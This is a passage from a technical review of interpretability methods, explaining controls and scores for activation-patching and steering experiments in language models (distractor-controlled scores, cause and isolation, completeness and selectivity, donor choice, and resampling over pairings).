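Mazaheri's residual-stream edit is a control of the third kind. It changed 29 answers in the same 80 pairs, so the weak effect of the attention output cannot be due to unsuitable prompts or an insensitive measure. The edit does not show whether the attention output had too little influence of its own or lacked support from the rest of the stream. Galeone and colleagues' success with code-block marks is less similar to their main test, because it involved a different behaviour, direction and dose. Xun reports checks on the instruments but no edit at the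 tested sites that reliably changed the answer, so the 43 null results have no comparable support.

A readout needs the same kind of check. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* planted an artificial final-answer signal in the activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of full strength. The probe found little sign of the final answer in the natural activations, but not because it was insensitive to that kind of signal. The paper's steering experiment failed its own check, and the paper does not count the null result as evidence against other studies that steered a model's answer.

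## Measuring specific and diffuse effects

An edit that changes a network's answer may have replaced the latent state, or it may have disrupted the computation enough to suppress the old answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases with three measurements. If the effect is specific, the answer predicted by the new value becomes more common than the other wrong answers, behaviours that do not depend on the state do not change, and the network keeps its general competence. A diffuse effect fails at least one of these tests.

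### Choosing the behaviours in advance

Researchers have to name the target and off-target behaviours before they run the edit. A network has so many behaviours that anyone who looks afterwards can find a few that did not change.

Measuring one off-target behaviour is rarely enough to show that an intervention is specific. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that tracked each property in two language models. Most features predicted only one of the four properties, but steering the best feature for one property often changed several. The features hardly interacted, but features can be free of interactions without being specific. Suppose steering feature A makes the past tense 30 points more likely and negative sentiment 20 points more likely,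 steering feature B affects only voice, and steering both adds these effects together. The two features don't interact, yet A is not specific to tense. A test that measured only tense and voice would miss A's effect on sentiment.

Some researchers define "specific" by comparing edits. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. An edit could meet that definition and still change many unrelated behaviours.

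### The distractor-controlled score

Mazaheri turns the earlier comparison between V and the unexpected wrong letters, W and Z, into a score. With *p* as the predicted answer and *D* as the set of unexpected wrong answers, or distractors, it is

*S* = P(answer = *p*) − (1/|*D*|) Σ P(answer = *d*), summed over every *d* in *D*

To see what this measures, suppose that the edit writes the new value in a share *g* of trials, breaks the computation in a share *b*, and does nothing in the rest. If the broken network chooses evenly among *k* options, then

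P(answer = *p*) = *g* + *b*/*k* and P(answer = *d*) = *b*/*k*

The difference is *g*, the share of trials in which the edit worked. Here are two possible results for 100 trials with four options, where the unedited network never gives the predicted answer:

| Predicted | Original | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Score | Rise over the unedited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
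| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the edit worked in 55 trials, broke the computation in 20 and did nothing in 25. In the second row, it broke the computation in every trial, but a comparison with the unedited run would still show an effect of 0.25. Mazaheri made that comparison and got six false positives in one run.

The score is exact only if a broken network has no favourite answer. If it gives the predicted answer with probability *q*ₚ and the average distractor with probability *q*_D, then

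*S* = *g* + *b*(*q*ₚ − *q*_D)

Suppose an edit breaks the network on half the trials, and the broken network chooses V 40 percent of the time and K, W and Z 20 percent each. If K is the original answer and V is the predicted one, the score is too high by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.10. If W is predicted instead, the distractors are V and Z, and the score is too low by 0.05. An edit can also favour one answer without breaking anything. For example, steering towards an emotion might make a model more likely to say yes.

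Assigning letters at random makes these errors mostly cancel out. In Mazaheri's experiment, the damaged model chose its least frequent letter 6 percent of the time and its most frequent 46 percent, but the average error was only 0.004 under one assignment of donors and −0.015 under another. The worst single pair was off by 0.11 under the first assignment and 0.22 under the second. If every pair were off by that much, the effects at layers 39, 42 and 45 would still be above zero, but the weaker effect at layer 36 would not.

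### Why accuracy belongs beside the score

The same score can come from a mild edit or a destructive one. Task accuracy, the share of trials in which the network still gives the original correct answer, distinguishes them. With four options, score *S* and accuracy *A* together fix the average rate of each distractor:

*d* = (1 − *A* − *S*)/3

Mazaheri edited layer 37 of Gemma 4 31B and got a score of 0.17 with an accuracy of 0.76, which implies that each distractor came up in about 2 percent of trials. In the main Qwen model, edits at layers 48 to 57 gave scores between 0.14 and 0.32, but accuracy was only about 0.2. At that accuracy, each distractor must have come up in roughly 16 to 23 percent of trials, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so most of the effect was damage.

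Accuracy can fall without damage, because every trial that switches to the predicted answer also loses the original one. At layer 40 of Gemma 4, the score was 0.55 to 0.65 and accuracy was 0.09 to 0.15. Mazaheri attributes this result to wholesale copying of the donor's late computation and does not count it as evidence that the edit transferred the language. But the numbers imply that the model gave the predicted letter about 70 percent of the time and each distractor only 7 to 12 percent, which resembles the first row of the table above more than the second. Also, if the edit had copied the donor's final answer, the model would usually have given the donor's own letter rather than the predicted one. Asking the model about a question mark under the same edit would help show whether the rest of its computation survived.

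Some copying of finished answers seems to occur near the output. In a smaller Qwen run, the predicted letter happened to be the donor's own answer in 8 of 60 pairs. Excluding these pairs barely changed the measured effect at layer 39 (from 0.433 to 0.442) but lowered it at layer 57 from 0.367 to 0.288.

All these scores come from making the model choose among the listed letters, so they cannot show whether an edited model would otherwise have written something else, as often happened after Muratore and Mathis's arithmetic edits.

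They also measure what they call collateral drift. For multiple-choice questions, they take the model's probabilities for every token except the listed answers, rescale them to add up to 1 before and after the edit, and compute

drift = ½ Σ |*p*_after − *p*_before|

Drift is 0 if the edit leaves the relative probabilities of the unlisted tokens unchanged, and 1 if it moves all the probability to tokens that had none. Because of the rescaling, drift does not measure how much probability the listed answers lost. For arithmetic, where answers span several tokens, Muratore and Mathis measure that loss instead. The two sums kept 29 percent of their original probability after the edit trained only on the balance between them, and 66 percent after the variant also trained to preserve that probability.

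### Cause and isolation scores

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark around entities with several attributes, such as cities, which have a continent, country and language. In one example, the recipient's prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor's text is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the donor's value for the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the recipient's prompt is instead "People in Paris speak", the same edit should leave the answer as French.

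For an edit to attribute *A*, the cause score is the share of prompts about *A* on which the answer changes to the donor's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the recipient's answer survives, averaged over those attributes. The benchmark combines them as

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Isolation)

This average is generous to useless edits. On prompts that the model already answers correctly, making no edit gives perfect isolation and a cause score near 0, for an average of about 50 percent. An edit that replaces every attribute at once has perfect cause and almost no isolation, and also averages about 50. Huang and colleagues tested methods on Llama 2 7B, editing the last token of the entity's name. The table gives each method's best layer, in percent:

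| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The first two methods therefore did worse than leaving the model alone, and even DAS did only a little better. The separate scores are more informative than the average. Editing more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

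Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score, so nothing discourages it from picking up other attributes. With its subspace for the continent, an edit also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a term for every attribute that should stay the same:

*L* = *L*_cause(*A*) + average of *L*_isolation(*A*′) over the other attributes *A*′

Even this training could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, although it could separate language from continent. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had difficulty with the same two pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model.

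A precise edit can still get a low isolation score. If the model infers a city's language from its country, then changing the country from France to Japan should also change the language from French to Japanese, but RAVEL counts that as a failure of isolation. Whether the language change is a side effect of the edit or a consequence of the new country depends on how the attributes are related inside the network, so listing a behaviour as off-target requires an assumption about those relations.

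The city scores in the earlier comparison of methods need the same do-nothing baseline, because half of those pairs ask about another attribute, which the edit should leave unchanged. For the continent in Gemma 2 2B, Muratore and Mathis report that a random subspace scored 61 percent on average over layers, replacing the whole activation scored 48, and DAS scored 75. The random subspace's score probably exceeds 50 because some donor cities are on the same continent as the recipient's. In the "Mary and John" task, the correct name does not depend on one of the two variables that the benchmark edits, so making no edit scores 100 percent on that variable. An accuracy score therefore cannot show whether a method found that variable.

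### Completeness and selectivity

RAVEL measures specificity in the model's answers, while *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures it in the edited activation, with probes that are not used to make the edit. In the latter paper's task, the model chooses the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". The target property is whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the off-target property is whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") is singular or plural.

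Both measures use the total variation distance *δ*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an edit that writes a new value,

completeness = 1 − *δ*(target probe after the edit, new value with certainty)

selectivity = 1 − *δ*(off-target probe after, off-target probe before)/*m*

where *m* is the largest shift possible from the off-target probe's starting point. Selectivity here is a property of an edit, unlike the selectivity of a probe in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean:

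reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the target probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The other probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This shift is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is about 0.82. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0, whereas a plain average would be about 0.5.

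The experiments used BERT. The table shows four of the six methods at the last layer, each at the strength that gave its highest reliability:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: move to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: project out the directions of linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
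| RLACE: project out an optimised subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method was reliable at every layer. Gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The most complete edits also changed BERT's behaviour most. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6 percent of the time, and AlterRep reversed almost all of these choices at most of the strengths tested.

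AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so at least part of the gap between them comes from AlterRep writing the opposite value, whereas INLP only removes the old one. Part may also come from the measure. After a removal, the target probe should give singular and plural equal probability. But every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probe wasn't trained on activations with number removed, and its output on them may not show how much number information remains.

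Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues later applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026). Their edit moves the last-layer activation in the direction that raises the logit of one verb form and lowers that of the other, without using a probe. The direction for changing "is" to "are" is *w*_are − *w*_is, where *w* denotes a token's output weights. On subject–verb agreement in Llama, the method had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep.

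The edit could have achieved those scores by writing the answer directly rather than the subject's number. At the last layer, a probe will usually classify an activation that favours "are" as plural, because "are" and plural subjects nearly always occur together. The difficulty of the selectivity test also depends on its off-target property. In one of the grammatical tests, that property was the type of the latest preposition, and all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models, so the measure could not distinguish them.

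### Selective necessity

When an edit removes a state instead of replacing it, there is no predicted answer to count. Researchers can still compare tasks. If a component is selectively necessary, removing it hurts tasks that need the state more than matched tasks that do not:

selective loss = accuracy lost on the task that needs the state − accuracy lost on the matched task

For Mazaheri's mean and zero replacements at layer 39, the matched task is the question about the question mark. Mean replacement lowered the score by 60 points on naming the language and 12 on giving the symbol but raised it by 8 on the matched task, so the selective losses are 68 and 20 points. Zero replacement lowered the scores on all three tasks, and its selective losses are only −6 and 14 points.

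The tasks also differ in how far accuracy can fall. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on the question mark and 25 percent on the language. If an edit reduced the model to guessing everywhere, accuracy would fall by about 42 points on the first question and 73 on the second. That 31-point difference would count as a selective loss even though the edit had no specific effect. The 68-point loss for naming the language is well above 31, but the 20-point loss for the symbol is below it and counts as selective mainly because accuracy on the question mark did not fall at all.

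Stable performance on a control task is informative only if the experiment could have changed it. Setting the output of the layer-39 perceptron to zero lowered the score on the question about the question mark by 22 points and did not lower the scores on the other two questions, so the control task was sensitive to edits at that layer.

No smaller component passed the same test. Replacing the layer's attention output with its mean changed accuracy by at most 2 points on any of the three questions. Replacing one attention head lowered accuracy on the symbol question by 6 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

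### The next mention and the final answer

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, published in November 2026, it is harder to judge whether an unchanged behaviour shows specificity. Qwen3.5-4B solved synthetic puzzles by reasoning in writing about several named candidates before answering. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The pattern reversed on exam questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention, though that test used a different model, probe and set of positions.

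The researchers first tried steering along the gradient of the probe. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer. A working edit should have changed that answer, but it changed in none of 400 cases. The edit did reach the model, because the same procedure changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases before a wrong candidate. Under the rule they had set in advance, however, the failed check made the steering results uninterpretable, so the paper draws no causal conclusion from them.

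They then replaced the whole activation at layer 20, just before the model mentioned a candidate B, with activity from elsewhere in the same written reasoning:

| Replacement activity | Next mention is C (%) | Next mention is still B (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| From just before a mention of C | 70.0 | 27.7 | 2.3 |
| From a random position | 8.6 | 52.4 | 39.0 |
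| From another mention of B | 0.6 | 98.2 | 1.2 |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

The swap had a specific effect on the next mention. When it displaced B, the model nearly always produced C. Activity from a random position had a diffuse effect. It displaced B almost half the time, but the model usually produced something other than C.

The final answer changed in about two of 397 runs with the swap (0.5 percent) and about one of 397 without it (0.3 percent). Two changes in 397 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent, so this swap rarely alters the answer. The researchers nevertheless decline to conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped activity. They designed the swap after the steering had failed, labelled it exploratory, and had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

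The 70 percent figure may not show that the model has a separate variable for the candidate it is considering. Just before a name appears, the activation has to contain whatever later layers need to write that name, so copying it should change the next mention even without such a variable. The final answers may have stayed the same after the swap because the puzzle remains in the prompt and the model can go on reasoning after one misplaced name. Their stability would have been more informative if another edit at the same layer had changed final answers.

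## Donors that carry the wrong activation

Copying activity from another run disturbs a network whatever that activity represents, because it may not fit the rest of the recipient's prompt. If a Swedish donor changes the answer from K to V, a researcher also needs to know how often V appears after an equally disruptive copy from a donor in another language. The part of the effect that depends on the donor's value is

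P(V | Swedish donor) − P(V | other donor)

Unlike the distractor-controlled score, which compares several answers under one donor, this difference keeps the answer fixed and varies the donor. If a damaged network favours V, that bias cancels out in the difference, provided both donors damage the network equally.

### What each donor rules out

Copying the recipient's own recorded activity back into it should not change its output. If the output changes, the procedure has a fault, such as a wrong layer or a loss of numerical precision. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), these self-copies produced exactly zero error.

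Copying a run's activity back into itself can't reveal that tokens are misaligned between two different prompts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found such a misalignment by using a donor with a different cue. The experiment copied activity into a run in which a model explained its decision, to test whether this also carried over a cue from the prompt. The readout moved by 0.194 with the original cue and by 0.189 with a different one. The effects were nearly equal because the code had matched tokens by position number, which put activity from the cue onto tokens of the main text.

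Copying activity from one prompt to another has no effect at positions before the prompts first differ, because the activity there is already identical. A null result at such a position is therefore not evidence about the latent state. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, found no change from copying activity over a source text that both prompts shared.

Using a donor from another run with the same value measures the damage caused by the replacement itself. A second Japanese passage should leave the answer at K, so any drop in K counts as damage. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) also uses donors that differ from the recipient in the relevant state but have the same final answer. In the language example, this could be a Finnish passage whose own table pairs Finnish with K. The edited network should answer W if the copy transfers the language, and K if it transfers the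 finished answer.

If the donor has a different known value, the behaviour should follow that value, so a Finnish donor should produce W and a Turkish donor Z. If the donor is unrelated, whether from another run or from a random position in the same run (as in the answer-decodability study), the prediction is only that the tested answer should not appear more often. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) copied activity from a prompt with a different rhyme word into Gemma 3 27B, which then followed the donor's rhyme in up to 96 percent of runs. Activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced that rhyme. This control was easy to pass, because a disturbed model has thousands of possible words and would rarely produce the right one by accident, whereas accidental matches are much more common when there are only four letters to choose from.

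A donor with the right value but different surface content tests whether the effect depends on the donor's wording, table or answer. *RouteVerify* (2026), which studies how models check the steps of a solution, takes such donors from other problems. They have the same label (correct or erroneous) as the donor they replace, and preferably a similar type of error at a similar position.

The table gives the predictions for the Japanese recipient, whose own table pairs Finnish with W, Japanese with K, Swedish with V and Turkish with Z.

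| Donor | Edit transfers the language | Edit transfers the donor's answer | Edit only disturbs the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient itself | K | K | K |
| Another Japanese passage, own answer M | K | shift towards M | fewer K, more of the other letters |
| Swedish passage, own answer R | V | shift towards R | same as above |
| Finnish passage, own answer K | W | K | same as above |
| Unrelated English prompt | no letter predicted | shift towards that prompt's next word | same as above |
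| Swedish passage with other sentences and another table, own answer T | V | shift towards T | same as above |

The English prompt also has a language, but the recipient's table happens to have no row for English. In other tasks, an unrelated donor may carry a value that the network can use, and the experimenter then needs a separate prediction for its effect.

Whether a donor is "wrong" depends on the behaviour being tested. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) asked models questions in several languages about images and copied in activations from English runs. When the donor came from a different question, 52 to 82.5 percent of the output was still in Latin script, because the donor was in English. The correct English answer appeared word for word in at most 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 to 25.5 percent when the donor was the same question in English. An English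 donor is therefore enough to change the script, but recovering the answer also requires the donor to come from the same question. Even then, the answer may have come from the donor rather than from the recipient's own computation.

Sometimes the wrong donor works nearly as well as the right one. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tried to repair hijacked answers to puzzles by copying activations from clean runs. Donor runs of the same puzzle repaired 60 percent of answers, and donor runs of other puzzles repaired 43 percent. In a similar set of 31 puzzles, one fixed donor for every recipient repaired 17 answers, compared with 19 for same-puzzle donors. Most of the repair therefore did not require information about the particular puzzle.

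### Splitting a number between two donors

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, took the two halves of an edit from different donors. They studied how Gemma 4 12B, a text-and-image model, represents the result of an addition or subtraction. They presented the problems as text or pictures, with results from 0 to 99. For each of the four combinations of format and operation, they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace at the last prompt token, after layer 43 of 48. Replacing the activation's component in this subspace with the donor's made the model write the donor's complete answer in 69.3 to 86.2 percent of cases.

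The four subspaces had different directions. Applying a text subspace to pictures of the same operation, or a picture subspace to text, recovered 53.2 percent of the effect on average. Rotating and rescaling the edit to fit the other format raised this to 91.4 percent.

So late in the network, the subspace might hold only the digit that the model is about to write. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and each of the ten digits has a vector of output weights. After subtracting their average, the ten vectors sum to zero and span nine dimensions. Let the columns of *U* be a basis for that span and the columns of *R* a basis for the 22-dimensional subspace. The singular value decomposition

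*U*ᵀ*R* = *A*Σ*V*ᵀ

gives a rotated basis *RV* in which the first nine directions contain all the overlap with the digit outputs. Juan and colleagues call these nine directions *D* and the remaining thirteen *L*. An edit to *L* can't change the digit scores directly, only through the computation in later layers.

*L* still contains information about the number. Juan and colleagues fitted a map between pairs of conditions on 80 numbers, then used *L* to identify the right number among 20 others, succeeding 75.5 percent of the time. Random 13-dimensional subspaces that didn't overlap with the digit outputs gave 38.3 percent, and chance is 5 percent. Knowing only the units digit would typically narrow the 20 candidates to about two, so *L* seems to contain more than that digit. But exchanging *L* alone produced the donor's complete answer in only 3.2 to 6.4 percent of cases, so on that evidence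 *L* could have been another readable state that the network hardly uses.

The edit with two donors is

*h*′ = *r* + *P*_D(*d*₁ − *r*) + *P*_L(*d*₂ − *r*)

where *r* is the recipient's activation, *d*₁ supplies *D*, and *d*₂ supplies *L*. Suppose the recipient's answer is 31, *d*₁ comes from a run with the answer 52, and *d*₂ from one with the answer 57. Both donors agree on the first digit, so any difference should appear only in the second.

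When both parts came from the 52 run, the model wrote 52 in 79.9 percent of cases. When *L* came from the 57 run instead, it wrote 57 in 69.2 percent and 52 in 3.7 percent. The probability of the first digit was nearly the same in both conditions (0.963 and 0.965). When *L* came from an unrelated number, the model wrote 57 in 8.9 percent of cases.

In another test, the donors differed in both digits. If *D* comes from 52 and *L* from 67, the prediction is a mixture, 57, that neither donor would produce:

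| Edit | 52 (%) | Mixture (%) | Original answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* and *L* from 52 | 74.5 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| *D* from 52, *L* from 67 | 4.7 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| *D* from 52 only | 10.4 | 7.5 | 17.4 |
| *L* from 67 only | 4.4 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| *D* from 52, *L* from an unrelated number | 8.7 | 49.1 | 10.9 |

In the last row, the mixture combines the tens digit from 52 with the units digit of the unrelated number. If the unrelated number is 38, for example, the mixture is 58. The model wrote the tens digit from *D* followed by the unrelated number's units digit in 49.1 percent of cases, almost as often as it wrote the corresponding mixture with 67. If the copy had merely disturbed the model, the units digit would have matched the donor's about one time in ten. When only *D* was edited, the units digit matched that of 67 in 8.7 percent of cases, close to chance. The last row therefore supports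 an effect specific to the value in *L* and does not indicate a failed control.

Juan and colleagues also traced how the edit reaches the second digit. They made the same edit with donors that shared a tens digit, supplied that digit as the next token, and changed nothing else. The units digit of the *L* donor was the model's top prediction in 77.6 percent of cases. Its average probability was 0.737, compared with 0.020 when *L* came from an unrelated number with the same tens digit. The edited information could reach the new token only through the keys and values stored at the edited position.

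These swaps can't show whether the network uses the whole number in *L* or only the next digit, because a two-digit answer has just one digit left to write. The evidence that *L* contains the whole number comes from reading *L* rather than editing it. A test with three-digit answers could vary the two later digits separately.

In a second model, Ministral 3 14B, the edits controlled the complete answer less often, but the pattern was the same. The model wrote the *D* donor's number 28.6 percent of the time when both parts came from that donor. It wrote the *L* donor's number 31.3 percent of the time when *L* came from another run with the same tens digit.

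### Repairing a false answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) compared donors by how often they turned a false answer into a correct one. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 20 random continuations for each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts gave at least two correct and two false continuations. On eight of those 27 prompts, Akarlar took runs with false answers and replaced the activity at one layer, just after the runs could first diverge.

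| Donor | Corrected | Trials | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run of the same prompt | 8 | 24 | 33.3 |
| Correct run of another prompt | 6 | 48 | 12.5 |
| Another false run of the same prompt | 3 | 24 | 12.5 |
| None (new random continuation) | 5 | 48 | 10.4 |

The experiment gives little evidence that the matched donor has a specific effect. Taken at face value, the control donors show that using activity from an arbitrary correct run is not enough, and neither is merely replacing one state for this prompt with another. However, the difference between correct runs of the same prompt and those of another prompt is uncertain (*p* = 0.056). The 33.3 percent is also the best result from 28 layers, which averaged 16.0 percent. If the true rate were 16.0 percent at every layer, 24 trials per layer would give a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the best of 28 independent layers would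 reach about 31 percent by chance.

The reverse edit, which copies activity from a false run into a correct one, produced a false answer in up to 87.5 percent of trials. Akarlar concludes that it is easier to push a model into a false answer than out of one. But control donors were used only in the repair direction, so the high rate could reflect damage that any foreign activity would do to a correct run. Even without an edit, these prompts led to a correct answer only about a tenth of the time. Copying activity from a second correct run of the same prompt would show how much of the effect comes from replacement alone.

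### The same value with new content

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether attention heads carry a rule separately from the tokens that illustrate it. The models saw groups of three arbitrary tokens and had to complete the last group. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Wessel copied the outputs of a few heads that apply the rule from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one.

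The matched donor included the recipient's example, while the control donor had the same rule but shared no tokens with the recipient. The last column gives the control donor's improvement as a share of the matched donor's.

| Model and rule | No edit (%) | Shared tokens (%) | New tokens (%) | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ABB | 57.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 78 |
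| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABB | 66.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 91 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ABA | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ABB | 55.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 44 |

The effect hardly depends on shared tokens in Llama, but part of it does in Gemma and especially in Qwen. In those two models, the copied activation therefore seems to include some information about the particular tokens.

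A donor with new tokens cannot supply the right answer, because the answer isn't in its prompt. But the recipient has one example of the rule, so the copy might only make the model more likely to repeat one of the two tokens, while the example determines which one. Recipients without an example avoid this problem. In these recipients, Llama followed ABA in 38.5 percent of cases and ABB in 38.0 percent with new-token donors, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 percent without an edit. The two rates with donors add up to less than 100 percent, so a model that often repeated one of the two tokens at random could also produce them. When Wessel copied a larger set of heads in Gemma, from donors that had the same tokens to complete as the recipient, the rates were 56.0 and 72.5 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the donor did affect which token the model chose, but it could have supplied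 the answer itself.

Wessel selected the heads by swapping rules between prompts with the same final tokens, which suggests that the heads carry the rule in some form. A donor with new tokens and the opposite rule would test whether that form depends on the tokens.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, varied everything that came before the relevant tokens. They trained 45 tiny networks on groups of three symbols. Each group has a hidden cause with the value plus or minus, and one of the symbols shows it. The other two each match the cause with probability *p*, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Seeing one matching symbol changes the log-odds of the cause by

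*λ* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.8, a plus symbol makes plus four times as likely as minus. Two plus symbols make it 16 times as likely.

In the basic test, donor and recipient differed only in the last symbol seen, and so in the evidence about the cause. The researchers copied the output of one attention layer at that symbol and measured how far the logits moved towards the donor's:

*R* = (*ℓ*_patch − *ℓ*_r) · (*ℓ*_d − *ℓ*_r) / ‖*ℓ*_d − *ℓ*_r‖²

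Here *ℓ*_r, *ℓ*_d and *ℓ*_patch are the logits of the recipient, the donor and the edited run. In each network, one attention layer was active, recovering a large part of the difference, while the other recovered almost none. The active layer was the first in 31 networks and the second in the other 14. Recovery stayed the same when the donor's earlier groups came from an independent draw in the same context, so the effect does not depend on a particular history. The direct connection that bypasses attention recovered 46.9 percent on its own, and Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that this connection and the active attention layer together account for the whole difference.

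*R* measures movement only along the line from the recipient's logits to the donor's. If the donor's logits minus the recipient's are (1, 0) and the edit moves the recipient's logits by (1, 3), *R* is still 1 despite the large change in the second logit. A recovery score therefore needs a separate check on the rest of the output.

### When the draw of donors changes the result

Even with the right types of donor, the result can depend on which donor each recipient gets. Mazaheri measured this in a task where a model follows objects through a series of swaps, testing 42 components on 140 problems with four random assignments of donors to recipients. The four assignments produced significant effects for 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, and only 14 components were significant under all four. Of the 12 that were significant under some assignments but not others, ten were single attention heads with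 very small effects.

The table shows how far the readout moved towards the donor's value (in percentile rank):

| Component | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 | Pairing 4 | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 39 | 0.0382 | 0.0346 | 0.0377 | 0.0505 | 4 of 4 |
| Attention output, layer 48 | 0.0118 | 0.0204 | 0.0226 | 0.0094 | 4 of 4 |
| Layer 39, head 15 | 0.0090 | 0.0079 | 0.0058 | 0.0094 | 4 of 4 |
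| Layer 39, head 17 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 2 of 4 |

Head 17 had a positive effect in every pairing, but the effect was significant in only two. A researcher who tested a single pairing might have reported the effect or dismissed it, depending on which pairing they used. The layer-48 effect was significant in every pairing, but its size varied more than twofold.

Components outside the 14 stable ones may also be real. If an effect has an 80 percent chance of being significant in each pairing, and the pairings are independent, it will be significant in all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent of the time. Averaging the effect over pairings uses the data better than counting how often it passes a threshold.

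To see what repetition achieves, let the effect on recipient *i* under pairing *k* be

*y*ᵢₖ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ

where *μ* is the average effect, *a*ᵢ is what is particular to the recipient and *e*ᵢₖ is what its donor adds. With *N* recipients, *K* pairings and independent draws, the variance of the average is

σₐ²/*N* + σₑ²/(*NK*)

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3 and there are 100 recipients. One pairing gives a standard error of 0.042, and four pairings reduce it to 0.034. More pairings cannot bring it below 0.030, because the recipients remain the same. Treating the 400 edited runs as 400 independent observations would give 0.021, which is much too small.

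The researcher should therefore average each recipient's results over the pairings, then estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole recipients, each with all its results. If several recipients come from the same source, the researcher should resample sources instead. *RouteVerify* has 290 pairs but resamples 235 groups of related problems. Mazaheri resamples whole passages because questions about the same passage are not independent. Akarlar's 24 trials came from eight prompts, but the reported tests treat every trial as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

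Control donors should also be assigned more than once. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reassigned donors from other items 50 times in each of five models. Donors from the same item restored almost all of the original effect or more, while donors from other items moved the result in the wrong direction on average. Repeating the assignment shows how much the control result varies by chance, and so whether the matched donor's advantage exceeds that variation.

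## Controls that break the structure of the state

A structure-broken control keeps chosen properties of an edit, such as its length or number of dimensions, but destroys the arrangement that supposedly carries the state. A wrong-activation donor instead supplies real activity that carries a different value. Suppose an edit towards Swedish changes the answer from K to V, and a scrambled edit of the same length does not. The edit's length alone then cannot explain the change. Other properties still could, because scrambling destroys much more of the edit's structure than the part that supposedly carries the state.

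### What each control keeps

The controls in this table keep more and more of the original experiment, roughly from top to bottom:

| Control | What it keeps | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Length of the change | Whether other directions that the network uses have the same effect |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Number of dimensions and a real donor | Whether a larger change would have the same effect |
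| Orthogonal complement | Everything from the donor outside the subspace | Whether the subspace carries more than the state |
| Direction with the natural covariance | Length and the usual pattern of variation | Whether the search favoured a direction for its effect on the output |
| Search with permuted labels | Data and search procedure | Whether the real labels stand in for a related quantity |
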